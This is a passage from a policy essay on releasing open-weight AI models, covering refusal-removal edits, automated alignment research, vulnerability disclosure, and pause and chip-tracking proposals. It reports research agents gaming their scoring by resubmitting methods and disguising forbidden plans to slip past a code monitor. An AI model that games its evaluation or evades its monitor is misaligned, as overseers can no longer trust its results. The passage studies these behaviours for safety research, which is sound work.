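This discovery gave anyone with the weights an easy way to switch off refusals, but safety researchers have also used it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents combined this kind of editing with safety training to make a model harder to trick.

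Closed developers can study their own models in the same way and invite outsiders to help. With open weights, researchers need no invitation, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat it on the same model. Small models are enough for much of this work, so the research benefits only partly support publishing the strongest ones. But Chen and colleagues note that some failures are new in the most capable models, or were so minor in weaker ones that nobody had built a test for them.

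### Agents that repaired ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is a tendency to behave in ways the developer does not want. Chen and colleagues chose ten, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each one, they ran the following process:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
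2. Five more agents, all running the closed model Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to retrain a small open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B.
3. A monitor, also running Claude, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. It disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
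6. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if the score on even one test does not improve, so they could not neglect any test.

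For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. That comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

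The work was cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost $960. At $3 per chip per hour, 150 half-hour training runs add $225. A university could work on one failure for about $1,200, plus the cost of the tests. Chen and colleagues published their code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also published theirs for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

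Chen and colleagues needed open weights for the models they repaired, but they do not report trying an open-weight model as the researcher. An open-weight model could probably repeat much of the work. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an automated audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues put Sonnet 5 at 156 on Epoch's index, about level with the open-weight Kimi K3. The task also resembles PostTrainBench, on which open-weight models have done well.

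The monitor might be harder to replace. Agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. A weaker monitor might miss more of this cheating. A group with Kimi K3 could test that within days by running the published code.

### Looking for flaws without permission

About 50 organisations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, on terms the company set. Until May they had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a scheme with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet every organisation at the least restricted level. A power company in a country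 on bad terms with Washington might not get that access.

Someone with open weights doesn't need such approval and can keep confidential code in-house. The security firm SRLabs reviews code with a local model so that the source code stays on site, although a cloud model still plans the work from file names and similar information.

Chinese models have already helped test new encryption. In September 2026 China published 119 proposals for future data-security standards and invited researchers everywhere to look for weaknesses. On 30 November researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese models with finding 63 flaws, 25 of them critical. A Z.ai model found 56 of the 63, according to Boursorama's *Les modèles d'IA chinois contribuent à détecter les failles de chiffrement*, a translated Reuters report.

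The Chinese models accounted for about 11% of the 556 flaws the researchers listed. Reuters does not say whether anyone ran downloaded weights, so the study is better evidence that Chinese models are useful than that downloading them was necessary. An Anthropic researcher did similar work with a closed model, Mythos Preview, finding an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for an American digital-signature standard. In both cases the flaws were in proposals, which the designers could fix or drop before the public relied on them.

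Defenders with open weights may still need a government's permission to publish what they find. Z.ai set up a public register of flaws found with GLM-5.3, which listed 2,436 by 18 August. Clouditera Security, an outside company, had submitted 56% of them, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai later took the register down and said future findings would go through state databases. Attackers have no such restriction, and Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

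### How far open weights spread power

In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei accepted part of the argument about power, agreeing that open weights widen access to the AI economy, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

There is little direct evidence of how large these benefits are. Özcan and colleagues found few studies and relied on indirect signs, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier. Contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America had also increased sharply. These figures measure participation but not how much power the participants have.

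A university with its own chips and its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a supplier, but a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same weights. Open weights therefore spread control over the use of today's models more evenly than they spread the ability to build the next generation.

### The lag as a head start

If a closed laboratory gives defenders a new model before the public, they can look for flaws while attackers still have weaker tools. The advantage lasts at most until an equally capable open-weight model appears. For a flaw that defenders report on the first day,

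time to spare = lag − time to write a patch − time for users to install it.

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, as estimated earlier from public tests, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between 7 August and 7 November. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. By convention, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users can update. If there is no patch, the finder usually publishes after 90 days. The slow case in the table assumes the patch arrives only on day 90.

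| | Average patch | Slow patch |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the patch | 14 days | 90 days |
| Installing it | 45 days | 45 days |
| Time to spare with a four-month lag | 63 days | 13 days too late |
| Time to spare with a seven-month lag | 155 days | 79 days |

The head start is therefore usually long enough to fix a single flaw, but the number of flaws makes it hard to fix them all in time. By 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. At that average pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take another four years. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

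The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Organisations that repair their own code can work much faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

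Defenders can also lose their head start before an open-weight model catches up. On 13 May, five weeks after Glasswing began, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported that AISI had found the two models comparable. Anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5, although attackers had to get round its safeguards.

Anthropic no longer expects flaws to stay secret for months, because other models increasingly find the same ones. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

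Early access helps only the defenders whom the supplier selects. An open release gives the model to everyone else, including small companies and volunteer maintainers, but attackers get it on the same day. Z.ai tried to combine early access with open release by waiting two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Based on Anthropic's average, that is enough time to write one patch but not to install it.

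### Which repairs can finish in time

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. The times below are rough, and the last is Amodei's estimate.

| What needs protection | What defenders have to do | Time needed | Would four to seven months be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online service | Change the company's own servers | Days to weeks | Usually |
| Software on users' machines | Write a patch and persuade users to install it | Weeks to months | For users who update promptly |
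| Power grids and internet protocols | Test changes on critical equipment or agree on a new standard | Months to years | Often not |
| Encryption in wide use | Replace it across many organisations | Years | No |
| People exposed to a new virus | Develop, make and distribute a vaccine | Years | No |

Encryption is an example of software that can be slow to repair even when a replacement exists. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that recent AI discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat to the cryptography they affected. The Paypers (2026) reports that the agencies still called for faster upgrades because they expect criminals and hostile states to obtain the same abilities. An upgrade can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and stored.

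Amodei's example in biology is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but producing and delivering billions of doses took much longer. A four-month warning that a model can help make a virus would not leave enough time to vaccinate a population, even if researchers knew which virus to expect.

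Supporters of the July industry letter say broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei disagrees. Both could be right about different fields, since the letter's claim is most plausible for software that its owners can fix quickly and Amodei's is most plausible for biology.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests dealing with slow defences by building them before anyone knows the exact threat. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, the speeding up of technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. He prefers defences that do not need a central authority to decide who deserves protection.

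His examples include secure software, early detection of disease and cleaner indoor air. An air filter in a school removes natural and designed viruses equally well, even before anyone has identified them. If enough buildings had filters, it would matter less that vaccines take longer than the lag. But fitting them in millions of buildings would take years and require funding.

Defensive acceleration does not automatically favour publishing a research-capable model. Buterin wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, and a general model can speed up attacks as well as defences. Supporters of open release can reply that small teams need capable models to build defences, and that under closed access a few companies decide which teams get them. This reply is strongest for software, which others can copy once one team has written it, and weaker for vaccines and air filters, because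 a better design still needs factories and installers.

### Whether safety work would keep pace

Safety research and capability research may progress at different speeds even when both use the same model. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only a short training run and a few tests. They expect harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, and fear that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability" as a result.

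If judging an idea for faster training takes half an hour on one chip, a university with 64 chips can test 3,072 such ideas a day. It can test only 32 safety methods a day if each takes two days on one chip.

Some safety questions have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce convincing safety research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work. Mistakes in capability research are easier to catch. For example, developers can measure whether a new method speeds up training.

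Wide access to these models could let independent groups repeat one another's experiments and catch errors that a single company had missed. They would catch fewer if they all relied on the same downloaded model, because its blind spots would affect both the original work and the checks.

A safety method also has to reach the people who need it, and it has no effect on a run whose owner doesn't use it. A holder in a hurry may skip a published fix that takes time or makes the model less useful. By contrast, a holder who finds a better training method can build a more capable model without anyone else adopting it.

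## Whether a pause could still hold

A pause in AI development is one way to gain time to patch software, check safety research and prepare for new viruses. Whether a pause can still hold after a research-capable model is released depends partly on what people agree to stop.

### Four kinds of pause

| What stops | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Training larger models | Perhaps 20 developers with very large data centres |
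| Using models to build their successors | Before release, a handful of laboratories; afterwards, 60 to 300 well-equipped holders and thousands of smaller ones |
| Releasing weights | About a dozen developers that publish large models |
| Running weights already released | Every holder, perhaps 5,000 of them |

A small group could agree to stop training larger models or to stop releasing weights, but one refusal does more damage to an agreement on releases. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since a developer that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, while one that keeps training gains only for itself.

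An agreement not to use models to build their successors needs only a few laboratories to take part until someone publishes a research-capable model, after which it needs hundreds of organisations. Stopping people from running the released weights would require thousands of holders not to use a file they already have.

### Waiting before each new generation

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

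The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were preparing for later coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request does not mention open weights, although open release could leave the laboratories unable to control the pace of research. Four days earlier, many technology companies had signed the industry letter defending open release.

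Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if all slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A few companies that deal with one another for years can sometimes keep an agreement to slow down, because each can punish a breach by speeding up again. This doesn't work with thousands of holders of open weights, because most of them would never learn who had broken the agreement.

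Dario Amodei proposed a more definite plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

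Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His second step would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). For the third, he imagined a speed limit on self-improvement, modelled on the SALT treaties that capped nuclear missiles, but thought it barely possible. The curbs he wants on chip sales, theft and distillation, listed in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, would keep Chinese developers behind for longer without requiring their consent.

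In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He instead asked Congress for a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait would last about 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that safety work would be exempt within narrow limits. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor's chain reaction.

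Anthropic is trying a shorter pause. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller experiments continue, and that Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Rojas adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety and security, in addition to the dozens who had already moved.

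Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead. The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the dangerous stage, so six waits would add only 84 days. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but is offering to brake slightly.

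Outsiders also have trouble checking this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month, which is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators with employee-level access could test that judgement.

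The proposed law would apply to companies developing models at or near the frontier, so a regulator could block an American company from publishing weights at that level. The law would not bind Moonshot in Beijing, or a university that uses Moonshot's weights without developing a frontier model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed in June that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, but they could not reverse a release once the weights were published.

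### Limits on how capable models may become

Governments or companies could set a ceiling on capability and raise it as safety methods improve, instead of making developers wait a fixed time. Amodei's proposed law includes a version of this. ABC News reports that the law would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

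On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on such limits themselves. He would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

A lower score means better predictions. The table uses OpenAI's scores from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts them into the model's typical probability for the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

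| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce many advances in basic training methods in quick succession as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, and no other developer had publicly agreed.

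Anyone with a model's weights can measure its perplexity on a text of their choice, so outsiders could check whether an open-weight developer had kept to the limit, but only after the release unless the developer gave them earlier access. Pachocki acknowledges a more serious weakness, which is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. People who have the weights also improve models mainly by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they could make large improvements without crossing his limit. The limit is much better suited to the initial training of large models, which few organisations can afford.

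On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of levels, where a company would have to show that it can handle the risks of each level before moving to it. UA.News notes that they did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

### Limits on chips and research

A draft treaty from November 2025 is much stricter, and it is the only one of these proposals meant to cover the whole world. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers the risk of human extinction too high to continue. The main rules are:

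- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 needs approval and monitoring.
- No one may keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside facilities that inspectors monitor.
- No one may do research that makes general AI models more capable, or that would help people evade the inspectors.
- Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. They can add sanctions and, as a last resort, act to disrupt a dangerous project.

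Under the pause, people could keep using existing models. But DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so their developers could not legally train another model on that scale. The chip limit would also affect people who only want to run large open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100 chips, twice the limit, so anyone running it on their own chips would have to do so in a monitored facility. Testing a new training method at a thousandth the scale of China's largest training runs would take 2 × 10^22 operations and need approval.

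Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures. They intend the treaty to take effect before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, because the models could find algorithms that make up for restricted hardware. Their draft does not contain these controls, which they say would be more invasive.

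### When outsiders draw level

Suppose a law requires a 90-day wait, and a closed laboratory releases its new model on the day it finishes training. The laboratory can use the model to build a successor from day 90. Holders can do the same as soon as an equally capable open-weight model appears, so

head start left = lag − waiting period.

The table uses three lags: the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed on Raschka's measure, Epoch's four-month average, and the nine months from the earlier example, in which a laboratory kept its model in-house for five months.

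| Lag | Head start left after one 90-day wait | Outsiders draw level if each wait costs 90 days | Outsiders draw level if each wait costs 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | None: holders start 26 days before the laboratory | During the first wait | During the second |
| Four months | 32 days | During the second wait | During the third |
| Nine months | 184 days | During the fourth wait | During the seventh |

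The last two columns allow for a new wait with each generation. A 90-day wait may set a laboratory back by less than 90 days, because it can keep using its previous model for research. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the laboratory does in those 90 days what it would have done in 45 with the new model, so it loses 45 days.

Anthropic's 14-day wait changes much less. Even if every wait cost the full 14 days, a four-month lead would last until the ninth.

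If the leaders stopped altogether, developers outside the pause would catch up in the time they had originally lagged behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months after the United States paused on its own. If both countries paused, they expect the next closest developer to need a couple of years. Any longer pause would have to bind developers in the rest of the world or hold them back some other way.

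### Whether followers slow down too

These dates assume that followers keep their speed when leaders slow down. That assumption may be wrong if followers depend on leaders' outputs, as American agencies say six Chinese companies do, and the leaders also stop selling their best models.

Suppose an open-weight developer trails the leader by four months and gets half of its progress from distillation. The one-half figure is invented, since nobody has published a measurement. If the leader stops training but keeps selling access to its model, the developer can keep distilling from it and catch up in four months. After that, it has no better model to distil from, so it progresses at half speed. A year into the pause, it is four months' progress ahead of the leader.

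If the leader has kept its latest model private, the developer may have to work at half speed from the start. At that speed, the developer catches up after eight months and is two months' progress ahead after a year. Keeping the model private gains the leader four months, but the pause still doesn't last the year unless the leader is willing to fall behind.

Events in 2026 partly tested the assumption. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. The best open-weight score on Epoch's index rose at about 9 points a year from early November to late January, and at about 10 points a year from then until mid-June, so open-weight developers did not slow down while Anthropic withheld its best model. But other laboratories kept releasing theirs, including GPT-5.5, so open-weight developers still had strong models to learn from. A proper test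 would require all the leading laboratories to withhold their models at the same time.

### Would a release make the pause futile?

People who think a pause would be futile after the release of a research-capable model can take most of their argument from Scher and colleagues' own reasoning. Even with limits on training, AI could become more capable through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three years to give the same protection. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the limit would have to fall below one chip in about 15 months.

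Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research. They think inspectors could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, and whistleblowers among them could report violations. But a downloaded model capable of the research would supply those skills to anyone who could rent enough chips. Inspectors would then have no list of experts to interview, and copies of the model might not report what their owner was doing.

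On this view, the pause would probably collapse before any outsider overtook the leaders. Laboratories that had stopped would see those holding the open-weight models making progress, and would press their governments to let them resume. Even a rumour that a hidden project had succeeded might be enough to end the pause.

The opposing view is that a better algorithm is of limited use without the chips to test it and train a large model with it. Even a start-up with 1,000 chips would need years to develop a comparable successor from scratch. Advanced chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, so governments can find most large projects. An agreement among the few organisations that own large data centres could stop the next generation of models, even if thousands of people were running the current one.

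This argument is strongest if the pause comes before the release. Governments could then include the open-weight developers in the agreement, and nobody outside it would yet have an automated researcher. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier, and he does not consider China on its own a strong objection to a pause.

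The two sides disagree about how quickly AI researchers with few chips can reduce the computing power that the next generation needs. Suppose a holder hides 128 chips that each complete 10^15 useful operations a second, for a total of about 4 × 10^24 a year. Suppose also that the next generation needs 10^26 operations with today's methods, 25 times what the hidden chips complete in a year.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Years until 128 chips could complete the training in one year |
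|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.9 |
| 9-fold | 1.5 |
| 27-fold | 1.0 |

The training would then take up to another year. If the next generation needed ten times as many operations, the figure in the second row would rise from 2.9 years to 5. A holder who found a way to improve the released model, rather than training a new one from scratch, could finish much sooner.

Nobody knows which row would apply. The threefold rate comes from a period when laboratories could run large experiments, which hidden holders would be unable to run. But those laboratories relied mostly on human researchers, while holders would have thousands of automated ones. At the threefold rate, a pause could give safety researchers the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A pause of several decades would fail in every row unless governments could also stop the research.

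### What governments could enforce after a release

Governments could still control chips, because the weights are of little use without them. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse and because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would need physical access at first, since the technology for checking chips remotely is at an early stage.

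Like export controls, chip tracking would work best against large projects. Extending it to small owners would require much more surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, though they think uncontrolled AI development carries the greater risk of authoritarian power. They consider it wrong to monitor consumers' computers, even if that becomes the only way to stop dangerous training.

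In his second essay, Amodei supports three American bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and the Chip Security Act. But export controls would not restrain American or European holders.

Checks by cloud companies would miss people using their own hardware. Even a company that could tell training from inference might not recognise AI research, because a model that plans experiments and writes code is running inference, just as a customer-service chatbot is. The company would have a better chance of detecting the experiments that train new models.

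Removing weights from hosting sites would do the least, because existing copies would remain. Governments can do far more to restrict a closed model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with American export controls.

Chip tracking is the main way to preserve a pause after a research-capable open-weight model is released, but it is also the slowest to set up. Governments would have to start locating chips well before the release, because a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models leaves little time to negotiate a treaty and send inspectors to data centres around the world.
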